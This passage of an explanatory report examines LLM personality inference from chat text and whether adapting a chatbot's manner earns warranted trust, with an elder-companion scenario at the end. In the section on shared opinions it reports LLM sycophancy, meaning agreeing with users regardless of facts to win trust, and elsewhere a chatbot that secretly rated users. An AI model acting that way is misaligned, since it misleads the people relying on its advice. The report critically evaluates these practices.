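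That 44% is a relative gain, not a gain of 44 percentage points. If the three groups were equal in size, guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, and a 44% improvement would bring accuracy to 48%, whereas adding 44 points would bring it to 77%. Under the bell-curve assumption, placing 48% of people in the correct third corresponds to a correlation of a little under .5. This would be a good result, but it concerns one trait and one kind of conversation that the researchers chose as an example.

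News reports differ on which traits are easiest to infer. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reported accuracy of up to 61%, with the best results for agreeableness and emotional stability and poor ones for conscientiousness. RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) named extraversion and neuroticism as the easiest traits. Emotional stability is the reverse of neuroticism, so the reports differ only over agreeableness and extraversion. Both could be right if one ranked traits by raw accuracy and the other by improvement over the baseline.

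Whether 61% accuracy is good also depends on the baseline. If 55% of users belonged to the middle group on some trait, a program that always answered "middle" would be right 55% of the time, and a classifier with 61% accuracy would be only six points better. If the three groups were equal in size, 61% would be a large improvement on guessing.

Zhu and colleagues provide an extreme example of a misleading percentage. They counted how often an LLM's score fell in the correct group (low, moderate or high) or the one next to it. Meta's Llama reached 100% on three traits when it was prompted to reason step by step. Its scores were concentrated in the moderate group, which is next to both of the others, so a moderate score always counted as correct. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and has a maximum of 1, was at most .11 for every LLM and trait.

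The topic of conversation affects accuracy as much as the method does. RBC-Ukraine reports that conversations about religion revealed conscientiousness and those about relationships revealed extraversion. The phone maker's customers will rarely mention either subject. The ChatGPT users also supplied an average of 93 chats each, while a support line may have only one per customer. Desmarais reports that longer histories gave better results.

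However, an agent can learn about personality without asking about it. In *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance*, Li (2026) scored personality from 133 chatbot transcripts in which people had answered questions about their vocational interests. These scores agreed with self-report about as well as scores from questions designed to assess personality, and in some cases better. The plain assistant in Peters and colleagues' study learned much less. This is probably because people talk about themselves when asked what work they would enjoy, but have less reason to when they want help with a battery.

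Results for one chatbot also do not carry over to another. In 2023 Fan and colleagues tested a chatbot on more than a thousand undergraduates, and *Understanding ourselves through AI* (Lubag, 2024) described it as inferring their traits effectively. Yet the scores of another commercial chatbot did not track self-report. The phone maker therefore needs its own test, in which customers fill in a questionnaire after an ordinary support chat. The test would need about 540 customers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .12.

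### Short texts and unjustified confidence

The customer's message about the phone has 50 words, half the shortest length Zhu and colleagues tested. To see how GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy depended on length, they gave it the first 100 words of each interview, the first 1,000 words or the whole transcript, which averaged almost 3,000 words. With 100 words, most correlations were below .06 and the one for extraversion was negative. The correlations were highest with 1,000 words, but none exceeded .22.

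The LLM's estimates did not become more cautious when it had less text. From 100 words, it gave more than 200 people a high score for openness, although only about 50 had described themselves that way. A cautious method would have scored nearly everyone close to the average.

It is safer for an operator to use its own test to find out how many words the method needs, and to store no score for customers who have written less, than to rely on how sure the LLM says it is. Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, had GPT-4 give each trait estimate a confidence score between 0 and 1. According to Matšenas and colleagues, those scores corresponded poorly to actual accuracy.

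### Repeated runs and different weeks

If a method gives the same text different scores on different occasions, the differences reflect randomness in the method. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini score 50 interviews three times, with the segments in a different order each time. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all runs give each person the same score, ranged from .81 for agreeableness to 1.00 for conscientiousness.

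These figures are excellent, but the scores barely agreed with self-report, so the figures show only that the LLM repeats its mistakes. Different LLMs also often made similar mistakes. When they scored traits directly, the intraclass correlation between LLMs was between .54 and .76. When they had to reason step by step first, it fell to between .11 and .34, and accuracy did not consistently improve. An operator that asks for reasons to make scores easier to explain may therefore make the scores depend more on which LLM it uses.

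Consistency over time is a harder test, because a trait should persist from one month to the next. One interview participant had just had a week full of recruitment events, group activities and meetings with friends. The LLM inferred an extraversion score of 4.5, while the participant's own answers gave 2.0. Rerunning the same transcript would most likely have produced another high score, but scoring what the participant said in a quieter week might have exposed the error.

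The phone maker can run such a test without questionnaires by taking customers who have contacted it at least twice, scoring each conversation separately and correlating the scores. For comparison, Soto and John's questionnaire scores correlated at .76 to .84 after eight weeks. If the inferred scores correlate at only .2, they mostly reflect what went wrong that day. A high correlation is necessary for accuracy but doesn't prove it, since it could also come from a lasting feature of someone's writing unrelated to personality, such as writing in a second language.

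### Scores that are too high or too low

LLMs tend to describe people favourably. In the 2025 interview study, all the LLMs gave too many high scores and too few low scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness. Of the 518 people, almost 300 more had high scores from the LLMs than from the self-reports. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to training LLMs to follow instructions, which may draw their descriptions towards a sociable, articulate norm.

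Part of the gap may come from the self-reports, though. The participants' average scores were 2.63 for agreeableness and 2.74 for conscientiousness, both below the middle of the scale. That is odd because people usually answer questionnaires in ways that make them look good.

Other studies found errors in a different direction. In Peters and colleagues, for example, GPT-4's scores were too low on all five traits, by about 0.4 points for openness and 1.6 for neuroticism on the five-point scale. The low neuroticism scores were flattering, but GPT-4 also rated users about 0.8 points less agreeable and 1 point less conscientious than they had rated themselves. An operator therefore cannot correct the scores by subtracting a standard amount for flattery.

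Such errors matter most when an agent compares scores with a fixed threshold. If it reassured only customers whose inferred neuroticism was at least 4, scores like GPT-4's would make it miss most of the anxious ones. Ranking customers against one another avoids this problem, unless the error is larger for some groups than for others.

### Errors that affect some groups more

Peters and colleagues compared errors by gender, age, race, education and income. GPT-4 underestimated neuroticism by 1.7 points for men and 1.4 for women. It underestimated conscientiousness by 1.2 points for participants above the median age and 0.9 for younger ones. If an agent used the same cut-off for everyone, older customers would look less conscientious than younger ones who had described themselves in the same way.

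The correlations differed significantly between groups in only two of 25 comparisons, both between income groups. For people earning over $50,000, the correlations were .14 for agreeableness and .06 for conscientiousness, compared with .32 and .24 for people earning less. With 25 comparisons, one or two such differences would be likely by chance. But with around 280 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only large differences and would usually have missed one of .10. Peters and colleagues call these results preliminary. According to the Michigan press release, Wright's study did not examine differences by age, gender or race.

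An average score can hide large errors for some groups. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) had a Llama model infer the age, gender and country of 1,057 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan from their chat histories. For gender, the model achieved a weighted F1 of .76, a measure that combines missed and false identifications and has a maximum of 1. But it classed half of the women as men, and it identified none of the users aged 45 or over.

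Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found that it relied on stereotypes, treating technical content as a sign of being male and contemporary interests as a sign of being young. An LLM could make the same kind of mistake with personality traits, for example by treating a blunt style that is normal in one country as low agreeableness. The phone maker should therefore recruit enough older customers and enough customers from each country it serves to report results for each group separately.

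### Whether the scores predict behaviour

All of these comparisons depend on self-report. Matšenas and colleagues call such validation inherently circular, since nobody can observe true personality directly. When an inferred score differs from a questionnaire score, the inferred one could in principle be more accurate.

A customer's approval of a profile is weak evidence that it is correct. Participants in that study gave both the LLM's scores and their questionnaire scores an average of 4 out of 5 for accuracy, even for extraversion and agreeableness, on which the two methods differed significantly.

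Comparing the scores with people's behaviour is a more independent test. Wright and colleagues found that the LLMs' scores predicted daily behaviours and mental health outcomes. According to the University of Michigan, these included stress, social behaviour, and whether people had received a diagnosis or sought treatment. This is the best evidence so far that LLM scores capture more than how people fill in questionnaires. But a diary can reveal such things directly. Someone who talks about seeing a therapist has disclosed that they sought treatment, and an LLM can rate them as anxious without any theory of personality.

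To avoid this, an operator should choose an outcome that happens after the conversation and that the customer has not mentioned. The phone maker might send every customer the same ten-step reset instructions and record who completes them. If customers with high inferred conscientiousness complete more steps, the score predicts something useful. The company should then check whether the score predicts completion better than a plain fact from the chat, such as whether the customer had already tried the steps in the manual. If it doesn't, the company does not need the score.

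## Testing whether adapting to personality earns trust

A score that predicts what customers do helps them only if the agent can use it to treat them better. One benefit advocates expect is greater trust. The phone maker's chatbot could be lively and talkative with customers it has scored as extraverts and more reserved with those it has scored as introverts. Both groups might then trust its repair advice more than if it wrote to everyone in the same way, which would be good for them only if the advice was good.

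### Similar or complementary personalities

People tend to like others who share their attitudes, values and personality, which psychologists call the similarity-attraction effect. People also apply some of their social habits to computers, even when they know computers have no feelings. Together, these observations suggest that users will like and trust an agent more if it displays their own traits.

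Nass, Moon and colleagues tested this idea on 48 people in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (1995), using dominance and submissiveness as the personality traits. They concluded that a few cues are enough to give a computer a personality and that people respond to it as they would to a similar human personality.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Does computer-generated speech manifest personality?* (Nass and Lee, 2000), introverts and extraverts visited a book-buying website and listened to five reviews in a synthetic voice. The voice was either loud and fast, to suggest an extravert, or softer, slower and more tentative, to suggest an introvert. Everyone heard the same reviews. According to HealthDay's *A Voice That's a Little Bit You*, which gives the number of participants as 72, people who heard a voice that matched their own personality were more likely to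 buy the book, trusted the reviewer more and thought the reviewer smarter.

The effect may not carry over to the phone maker's chatbot, which has only text. *Does computer-synthesized speech manifest personality?* (Nass and Lee, 2001) included an experiment on an auction site where both the voice and the text had a personality. *User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use* (Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues, 2022) points out that Nass and Lee found a matching effect for an extraverted voice but no similar effect for extraverted text. People's reactions to computers may also have changed since then. When researchers repeated early experiments on social responses to desktop computers about 30 years later, people no longer reacted in the same way.

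The rival hypothesis is that people prefer an agent whose personality complements their own. In *Can Robots Manifest Personality?*, 48 introverts and extraverts met AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which behaved as either an introvert or an extravert. Participants favoured the robot whose personality was the opposite of their own. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) cites an experiment by Isbister and Nass in which people also tended to favour an on-screen character whose personality complemented theirs.

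Both hypotheses give an operator a reason to infer personality, but they imply opposite adaptations. If the phone maker chose the wrong adaptation, accurate profiles would do more harm than inaccurate ones, because more customers would get the manner that suits them less.

### Shared personality and shared opinions

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) tested the effects of matching an AI's personality and opinions to the user's, with a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK. Participants answered the BFI-2's questions on extraversion and gave their views on one of five topics, such as space exploration or higher taxes for the rich. They then discussed the topic with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The researchers had randomly assigned it instructions to be extraverted or introverted and to argue for or against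 the proposal. In sample transcripts, the extraverted version opens with "I'm excited to chat" and the introverted one with "I'm looking forward to discussing".

Afterwards, participants rated three statements from 1 to 5: "I am confident in the chatbot", "The chatbot is reliable" and "I can trust the chatbot". Average trust was almost the same for the extraverted agent (3.42) and the introverted one (3.37). Sharing the participant's opinion raised trust by about .22 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) for each standard deviation increase in agreement. This figure, the standardised β, was about −.07 for shared personality, so any effect of matching personalities was a slight decrease in trust.

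The table shows the difference on the original scale, where its size is easier to see. It gives the average trust that the study's regression formulas predict for people one point above or below the midpoint of the five-point scale for extraversion or opinion.

| Participant | Trust in a matching agent | Trust in an opposite agent |
|---|---|---|
| Introvert | 3.17 | 3.47 |
| Extravert | 3.39 | 3.56 |
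| In favour of the proposal | 3.66 | 3.18 |
| Against the proposal | 3.67 | 3.08 |

The extraverts' small preference for the opposite agent could easily be chance. The introverts' 0.3-point difference probably isn't, and it contradicts similarity-attraction. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts found it hard to keep a conversation going with a reserved agent, while extraverts could keep it going on their own. People may also be used to extraverted chatbots, since most LLMs behave that way by default.

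Shared opinion had a much clearer effect, and an agent can agree with a user without a personality profile. If a customer writes that last week's software update must have broken their phone, a chatbot could earn more trust by agreeing than by adopting a manner that suits their personality, even if the battery is at fault. LLMs already tend to agree with users regardless of the facts, which is called sycophancy. Eder and colleagues note that this tendency can arise from training without anyone intending it.

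The experiment covered only extraversion, in one short conversation about a debatable topic, whereas a repair has a right answer. The researchers also didn't ask participants whether the introverted agent seemed introverted. They used LLMs to check this instead, and GPT-5 identified the intended personality in 47 of 50 simulated conversations. People may see such an agent differently. When Völkel and colleagues designed an introverted chatbot, users rated its extraversion at 3.32 out of 5, close to the 3.41 they gave to a chatbot meant to be average.

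### Results that seem to favour matching

Rahman and Desai reached a more favourable conclusion than Eder and colleagues. They had 150 people in the US plan a day in New York with GPT-4o, which expressed all five traits at a low, medium or high level. Then they calculated how closely each user's questionnaire scores matched the agent's traits:

alignment = 1 − d/√80

The distance d is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the user's and the agent's five scores. Its largest possible value is √80, when all five scores differ by 4 points, so alignment runs from 0 to 1. Alignment correlated with trust at .29.

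Much of this correlation may come from differences between the agents. The medium agent counted as a 3 on every trait, and nobody can be more than 2 points away from that, so alignment with it could never fall below .5. With the low and high agents, it could fall to 0. For example, once neuroticism is reversed to emotional stability, the illustrative scores that an LLM might give the customer with the failing phone produce an alignment of .83 with the medium agent, .48 with the high one and .47 with the low one. The medium agent also had the highest average trust, at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 5.5 for the high agent and 5.3 for the low one. If everybody found a moderate manner more trustworthy, whatever their own personality, alignment and trust would still be correlated.

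Rahman and Desai therefore checked whether alignment still mattered after allowing for which agent people had used. It explained a further 2.5% of the differences in trust. They give two p-values for this result, .049 and .084, one on each side of the usual .05 threshold. Alignment's extra contribution was not significant for the other ratings they report, such as likeability and enjoyment. There is better evidence for a moderate manner, at least over a flat one. One user found the high agent "exhausting" and compared it to a teenage cheerleader. An operator can give everyone a moderate manner without profiling anyone.

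Hofer, Haag and colleagues found a similar puzzle in messages encouraging people to exercise. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), 90 people recalled five situations from the past week and rated messages that an LLM would have sent them. Half of the LLM set-ups used the person's Big Five scores. Individual messages that used the scores got no better ratings than those that did not, but people who received a larger share of messages based on the scores rated their messages as more personalised, appropriate and professional.

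Hofer and colleagues suggest that rapport may build up over many messages. But the shares ranged only from 40% to 57%, and people received about 26 messages each, so the two extremes differed by four or five messages. So few messages probably would not improve people's view of the whole set unless they were better themselves. The LLM also determined when to send a message, so the shares were not random. As the researchers acknowledge, their design cannot separate a build-up of rapport from lasting differences between people.

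Völkel and colleagues tested longer use, although they did not measure trust. In their study, 34 people used three stress-tracking chatbots for four days each. The chatbots were meant to be extraverted, average or introverted. The extraverted chatbot was the favorite of 21 people, the average one of seven and the introverted one of six. People's own traits did not significantly predict which chatbot they wanted to use again. The sample was too small to reveal a weak effect, but the study does show that people can disagree about a chatbot's manner for reasons other than their Big Five traits. Some praised the extraverted chatbot because it was informal, while others rejected it for that reason.

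People's preferences can also differ from their behavior. Participants wrote about 36 words per stressful event to the average chatbot and about 16 more to the introverted one. They may have taken its formal manner more seriously.

There is some evidence for matching in voice assistants, but only for extraverts. *Busting the one-voice-fits-all myth* (Snyder, Mendu and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered experiment with 401 people, found that extraverts appreciated an extraverted assistant, while introverts had no particular preference. People who could not customise the assistant preferred an extraverted voice. If these results hold, the operator can use an extraverted voice for everyone.

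Researchers have studied other traits less. Rahman and Desai cite a study by Amin Kuhail and colleagues in which matching an adviser chatbot's extraversion to the user's had significant effects, but matching its agreeableness or conscientiousness had no strong effect. They also cite Spagnolli and colleagues, who found no significant benefit from matching a text-based health assistant to its users' Big Five profiles.

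### How wrong profiles weaken the effect

The studies by Nass and Lee, Eder et al., Rahman and Desai, Völkel et al., and Hofer et al. all took users' traits from questionnaires. An agent that infers traits from conversation will get more traits wrong, so any benefit will be smaller.

Suppose customers trust a matching agent 0.2 points more than a mismatched one, which is more optimistic than Eder and colleagues' results suggest. If the phone maker randomly gave half of its customers a lively agent and the other half a reserved one, half would get a match. A perfect profile would match everyone, raising average trust by 0.1 points. The scores from Peters and colleagues' plain assistant would place about 54% of people on the correct side of the median, so using them would raise average trust by only 0.008 points (0.04 × 0.2). Their chatbot that secretly rated users would place 65% correctly,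 for a rise of 0.03 points.

Adapting to the wrong personality may also be worse than not adapting at all. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) describes a study by Braun and colleagues in which drivers liked and trusted an in-car assistant more if it matched their personality, and less if it was mismatched. At 54% accuracy, the phone maker would give almost as many customers the wrong manner as the right one.

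### When more trust helps the user

Even if adaptation did earn more trust, this would not show that users were better off. In Nass and Lee's bookshop experiment, people trusted the reviewer more when the voice matched their own personality, although the words were the same and the reviewer was no more reliable.

Trust is what the user feels or does, while trustworthiness is whether the agent's advice is correct and serves the user. Trust is warranted when it follows trustworthiness, so that people rely on an agent when it is right and not when it is wrong. A questionnaire item such as "Can you trust the chatbot?" cannot measure whether trust is warranted, because a confident but unreliable agent can score as highly as a reliable one.

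Suppose the phone maker's chatbot advises 100 customers and gives 80 of them the right answer. The table compares two hypothetical versions of the chatbot that give the same advice in different styles.

| Version | Right answers that customers follow | Wrong answers that customers follow |
|---|---|---|
| Standard manner | 56 of 80 (70%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Adapted manner | 64 of 80 (80%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

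Customers trust the adapted version more, and eight more of them get their phones repaired. But six more follow bad advice, and they lose their photographs if they are told to reset the phone before backing it up. Customers are also worse at telling good advice from bad. The gap between the percentage of good advice they follow and the percentage of bad advice they follow shrinks from 30 points to 10. The company should make the answers more accurate before making them more convincing.

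Rahman and Desai call personality alignment a "trust slider" and warn that users may not notice its influence. They suggest that designers may need to reduce alignment in health or finance to keep users sceptical. Eder and colleagues mention delaying an AI's recommendation, or showing it only when the user asks, as another way to limit over-reliance.

People who like an agent don't always believe it. Snyder and colleagues' assistants gave people false information about COVID-19 vaccines, so distrust was warranted. The researchers report that automatic matching could make users resist the information, and that as many as 38% of unvaccinated participants changed their minds in favour of vaccination. According to NJIT's *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests*, 41 of the experiment's 108 unvaccinated participants said they would get vaccinated, so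 the 38% covers all of them and is not the effect of matching alone. The result still shows why a developer should measure what people do with bad advice instead of assuming that a likeable agent will persuade them.

### A test with four versions

To find out whether a profile earns warranted trust, a developer should randomly give each participant one of four versions of the agent.

1. The unadapted version uses the same moderate manner for everyone.
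2. The adapted version uses the manner that the participant's inferred profile calls for, such as lively for people above the median on extraversion and reserved for people below it.
3. The wrongly adapted version does the opposite. Because the dividing line is the median, it produces as many lively and reserved conversations as the adapted version. If the adapted version does better, the reason must be the fit between manner and person, not the general appeal of one manner.
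4. The user-chosen version lets participants pick a manner themselves and needs no profile.

*From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to include the user-chosen version. Its 60 participants adjusted a chatbot's personality with eight sliders during three kinds of conversation. Their trust in the chatbot averaged 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.57 for their trust in automation generally before the study. The study had no comparison group, so people might have trusted the same chatbot just as much without the sliders. But the settings people chose varied with the task, which a fixed personality profile would miss. When they wanted information about handling stress, 38% ended up with a calm assistant that was low on most traits, while most people discussing a nightmare ended up with a more engaged partner.

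All four versions have to give the same advice, or the developer won't be able to separate the effect of manner from the effect of content. The developer should write the repair steps once, let the LLM change only the wording around them, and then check that no step is missing. The developer should also tell all participants the same thing about personalisation. Snyder and colleagues included a group who believed that their assistant suited their personality when it was random. A developer can use such a group to find out whether people respond to a real match or only to being told that there is one.

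The agent must deliberately give some wrong advice. Participants could repair test phones with nothing valuable on them, choosing a solution before they read the agent's advice and then deciding whether to change their minds. The developer records how often participants follow right and wrong advice from each version of the agent, and afterwards tells them which advice was wrong. Trust ratings are useful as a secondary measure. Participants should also return on several days, since a manner that is charming at first may become tiresome.

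The less accurate the profiles, the more participants the test needs. If a true match is worth 0.2 points of trust and ratings vary about as much as in Eder and colleagues' study, a developer with perfect profiles would need about 470 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the adapted and wrongly adapted versions. The developer would need about 5,300 per version if the profiles were right 65% of the time, and about 74,000 if they were right 54% of the time. Running the test first with questionnaire scores therefore needs fewer people. If adapting to those scores makes no useful difference, adapting to less accurate inferred scores is unlikely to, and the developer can stop there.

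If it goes ahead with inferred scores, the comparisons lead to different decisions.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The adapted version does no better than the wrongly adapted one | Drop the profile, and use whichever manner works best for everyone |
| The adapted version beats the wrongly adapted one but not the unadapted one | Keep the standard manner |
| The user-chosen version does at least as well as the adapted one | Let users choose |
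| The adapted version makes people follow right and wrong advice more often | Do not adapt, and improve the advice first |
| The adapted version beats the other three, and people follow only right advice more often | The profile earns warranted trust, so weigh this benefit against the risks to users |

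## Deciding whether a companion for older people should infer personality

A conversational agent's manner matters more in a companion for an older person who lives alone than in customer support, because the companion's main purpose is conversation. A customer with a broken phone can put up with an unsuitable manner if the repair advice works. The companion may also talk with the same person every day for months, which gives it far more evidence of their personality than one support chat would.

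If a companion could judge how talkative, anxious or curious someone is, it could better decide when to start a conversation, what to suggest and how to encourage them. It might greet a talkative woman as soon as she comes into the kitchen. It might tell an anxious man, the evening before a hospital appointment, exactly what will happen there.

This hope combines three claims: that companions reduce loneliness, that personalisation makes companions better, and that personalising by inferred personality works better than personalising by what people have said or chosen. Evidence for one claim does not establish the others.

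### Whether companions reduce loneliness

ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, is a talking tabletop robot with a screen. It starts conversations, gives reminders and encourages contact with family. Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze (2024) report in *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* that 80% (about 138) of 173 people who had used it for over 30 days agreed that they felt less lonely with it. This leaves out anyone who stopped using it sooner. If another 100 people had stopped in the first month without feeling any better, the share would be 51%. The survey figure also doesn't show how many would have felt less lonely with a weekly phone call from a volunteer.

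More recent field results come from small studies or interested parties. In *Leveraging an AI-Driven Voice Companion to Enhance Mental Health in Older Adults* (2025), 28 residents, mostly in nursing and assisted-living homes, enrolled for phone conversations with an AI, and 23 completed four weeks. *AI Companions Are Having a Moment*, published by LeadingAge, an American association of care providers, reports that the residents' symptoms of depression and anxiety fell. RiverSpring Living, which collaborated on the study, is a patron of LeadingAge's technology programme. The five residents who left matter in a study this small. If those who felt worse were more likely to leave, average symptoms among those who stayed could improve even if the calls helped nobody.

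Temasek Foundation's *First-of-its-kind Singapore study shows AI social robots improve well-being across generations* announces a 12-week study that the foundation supported. The robot, LOVOT, resembles a pet and responds with movements and sounds instead of conversation. If it improves well-being, it does so without interpreting anything people tell it about themselves.

An, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health*, reviewed 72 papers and found low acceptance and mixed effects on health. The papers appeared before 2024, so they offer little evidence about LLM companions. Satake (2026), in *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*, studied whether people in the UK and Japan found an LLM robot acceptable, but not whether it worked. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating Elderly Individuals’ Acceptance of Artificial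 Intelligence (AI)-Powered Companion Robots*, cite research in which most respondents felt lonelier and more uncomfortable with a companion robot. Companions may well help some lonely people, but these results don't show how many, or for how long.

### Whether personalisation makes companions better

Older people often ask for personalisation. Irfan and colleagues held workshops with 28 Swedish speakers aged 65 and over, who watched a researcher talk briefly with an LLM-powered robot and then discussed everyday situations. The participants expected a companion to remember the names and ages of family members, refer back to earlier conversations and suggest films they would like. They also wanted it to talk actively when they were alone and listen quietly when they had company. *What Do Older Adults Want* studied a robot that recalls previous conversations.

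All of this depends on facts about the person and their current situation. A robot does not need an extraversion score to store a grandson's name or detect visitors in the room. Irfan and colleagues describe a chatbot that phoned socially isolated middle-aged people. Users thought it helped with loneliness but found it impersonal, because it never followed up on what they had told it. Storing facts from earlier calls would fix that without inferring personality.

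*It Seems to Understand My Heart* comes closer to testing personalisation. Its agent, PersonaBot, built a description of each user, paired them with an agent persona they preferred, and adapted it over eight weeks. Users perceived more empathy in PersonaBot than in an agent without personas, and their engagement with it declined more slowly. But the study had only eight participants, who together sent 1,005 messages, or a little over two per person per day. PersonaBot also differed from the comparison agent in several ways, so we cannot tell which of them helped. Even if engagement declines more slowly, users may not be less lonely.

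Users can also personalise a companion themselves. Olatunji, Falcon and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults*, recommend letting users adjust a robot's voice, speed, language and sociability, and cite evidence that such options can improve acceptance. A companion that infers personality therefore has to work better than one with a good memory and a few settings.

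### Whether inferred personality adds anything

For *Exploring Older Adults Perceptions of Personalities of LLM-Powered Conversational Companions*, Shahid (2025) built a smart-speaker companion with different personalities. Older people tried it in a laboratory and then at home, kept diaries and gave interviews. They could tell the personalities apart but disagreed about which they liked. Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) add in *Tell Me Why, When, and How* that preferences in the related published study differed between short laboratory sessions and longer use at home. If people's preferences change as they get used to a companion, a stable trait score will predict them poorly. Shahid recommends letting users personalise the companion.

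Mathur and colleagues' own study suggests that one part of a companion's manner can be the same for everyone. They showed 140 older Americans illustrated scenes in which an assistant called Robin reminds a man called Arthur to do something or warns him of danger, then explains why. Each participant heard a Robin that was warm, blunt, outgoing or reserved. On rubbish day, for example, the blunt Robin tells Arthur to "take it out now", while the warm one says "I thought a reminder now might be helpful".

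Participants rated the warm version above the blunt one on six of seven measures, including trust and likeability, but not on intelligence. Outgoing and reserved versions did equally well overall. There was no neutral version, so the study doesn't show whether warmth raised the ratings or bluntness lowered them. Either way, an operator can avoid bluntness without inferring users' personalities.

In emergencies, participants preferred explanations that cited current sensor readings to ones that cited earlier conversations, but for routine reminders they had no preference. Sensor evidence raised trust ratings most for the reserved Robin, by 0.31 points on a five-point scale, and hardly changed them for the outgoing Robin. A companion can tell an emergency from a routine reminder without knowing anything about Arthur's character. However, the participants were reacting to a story, and they were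 comfortable enough with technology to take part in online research.

*Like My Aunt Dorothy* (2023) found a link between users' own traits and the speech style they preferred. A hidden researcher operated a voice assistant that spoke either formally or informally to 34 people aged 50 to 64 and 24 aged 65 to 80. The older group preferred informal speech, especially those low in agreeableness. But if agreeableness mainly affects how strongly they prefer it, informal speech is a sensible default for the whole group. A group of 24 is too small to rule out a minority who would prefer formal speech. In *Beyond Functionality* (2024), one of 20 older people helping to design a voice assistant suggested offering several personas and letting each user pick, which would be a simple way to find out what each one prefers.

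Other researchers have studied whether certain kinds of people take to robots more readily. In *Attitudinal Change in Elderly Citizens Toward Social Robots*, Damholdt, Nørskov and colleagues (2015) had 14 residents of a Danish rehabilitation centre eat lunch with a robot that a staff member operated from another room. More extraverted residents became more open to a personal relationship with it (r = .62). With only 14 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .1 to .9, and the researchers did not correct for testing many correlations at once. Shade (2025) ran a randomised pilot with 50 people over 60 who lived alone with chronic pain, and concluded that extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness may influence how they use a voice assistant.

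Even if personality were firmly linked to use, an operator would not know what to change. If introverts use a companion less, they may need a different companion, or they may want less company. In Liu and colleagues' survey of 452 older people in China, those more familiar with companion robots saw less risk in them. That finding is easier to act on, because an operator can increase familiarity by giving people time to try a robot.

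The best-known experiments on matching a robot's style to its user's personality concern exercise. *User–robot personality matching and assistive robot behavior adaptation for post-stroke rehabilitation therapy* (Tapus, Țăpuș and Matarić, 2008) describes a robot that encouraged people through rehabilitation tasks. Its style ranged from challenging, intended for extraverts, to nurturing, intended for introverts. People preferred the style that matched their questionnaire scores. In further experiments, the robot also adjusted its distance, speed and words to how well the person was doing, and performance improved.

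This is early evidence for personality matching, but the robot responded to performance as well as personality. The improvement may therefore have come from noticing which encouragement worked, which a companion can do without a personality profile. The traits also came from a questionnaire rather than from inference, and success at exercises doesn't show whether a companion would reduce loneliness.

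None of these studies compares a companion that uses inferred traits with an otherwise identical one that does not. Such a trial would give two groups companions with the same memory for facts and the same settings, add the inferred profile for one group, and measure loneliness some months later. For an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in loneliness scores, it would need about 390 people per group if the improvement were a fifth of a standard deviation, and about 1,570 if it were a tenth. Until someone runs such a trial, an operator has no good reason to expect a benefit from the profile.

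### When illness or grief looks like a trait

Cues that suggest personality in a healthy adult can have other causes in an older one. Parkinson's disease often makes a person's voice quiet and flat, which was a cue to neuroticism in Mairesse and colleagues' recordings. Some people with hearing loss speak as loudly as extraverts because they can't hear themselves well. Someone with failing memory may ask about the same appointment five times and seem anxious, or miss it and seem careless.

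The companion can cause errors too. Irfan and colleagues put the accuracy of speech recognition for adults at 70% to 85% in 2024. At 80%, ten words of a 50-word answer would be wrong. Their earlier trials of an LLM robot with older people also had frequent interruptions. If a person loses the turn each time they pause to find a word, the transcript will be full of short answers.

Illness affects people's answers to personality questionnaires, so questionnaires do not solve the problem. Damholdt and colleagues avoided one because it included the statement "I have less energy and I am more tired than most people", which residents recovering from a hospital stay might agree with whatever their character. In Soto and John's questionnaire, four of the twelve statements about extraversion concern energy and enthusiasm. If exhaustion lowered someone's score on each of the four by two points, their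 average extraversion score would fall by 0.67 points (4 × 2 ÷ 12), even if they were as sociable as ever. An inference program that also mistook exhaustion for low extraversion would match the questionnaire score and so appear accurate.

Developers may not notice such errors if they test on younger people. Nardelli, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto (2025), in *Designing Empathetic Companions*, tested a companion robot's personality on 28 people with an average age of 27. Studies of older people also have gaps. An and colleagues found that most recruited mainly women and highly educated people, and Damholdt and colleagues excluded anyone with suspected dementia or severe hearing loss. The quietest people may hardly appear in the data. In *Predicting Older Adults’ Characteristics Using SARs Through Conversational Interaction* (2025), only 40.8% of 191 older people (about 78) actively interacted with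 the robot, so a method that works for them may fail for the rest.

Mistaking a symptom for a trait is worse than an ordinary scoring error, because people will adapt to something they might have treated. If a companion adjusts to depression as though it were introversion, it makes the depression easier to overlook.

### A widower who has gone quiet

Suppose a 78-year-old man's wife died two months ago. He used to chat with his companion agent about football and the garden. Now he often ignores its morning greeting or answers with only a word or two. The agent's estimate of his extraversion has dropped from 3.4 to 2.1.

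Suppose the companion treats the new score as accurate. It starts fewer conversations, suggests crosswords instead of the bowls club and stops offering to ring his friends. If it also sets the number of conversations it starts each week to the number he answered the week before, it creates a feedback loop. If it starts 28 conversations in the first week and he always answers half, it will start 14 in the second week, seven in the third and only three or four in the fourth.

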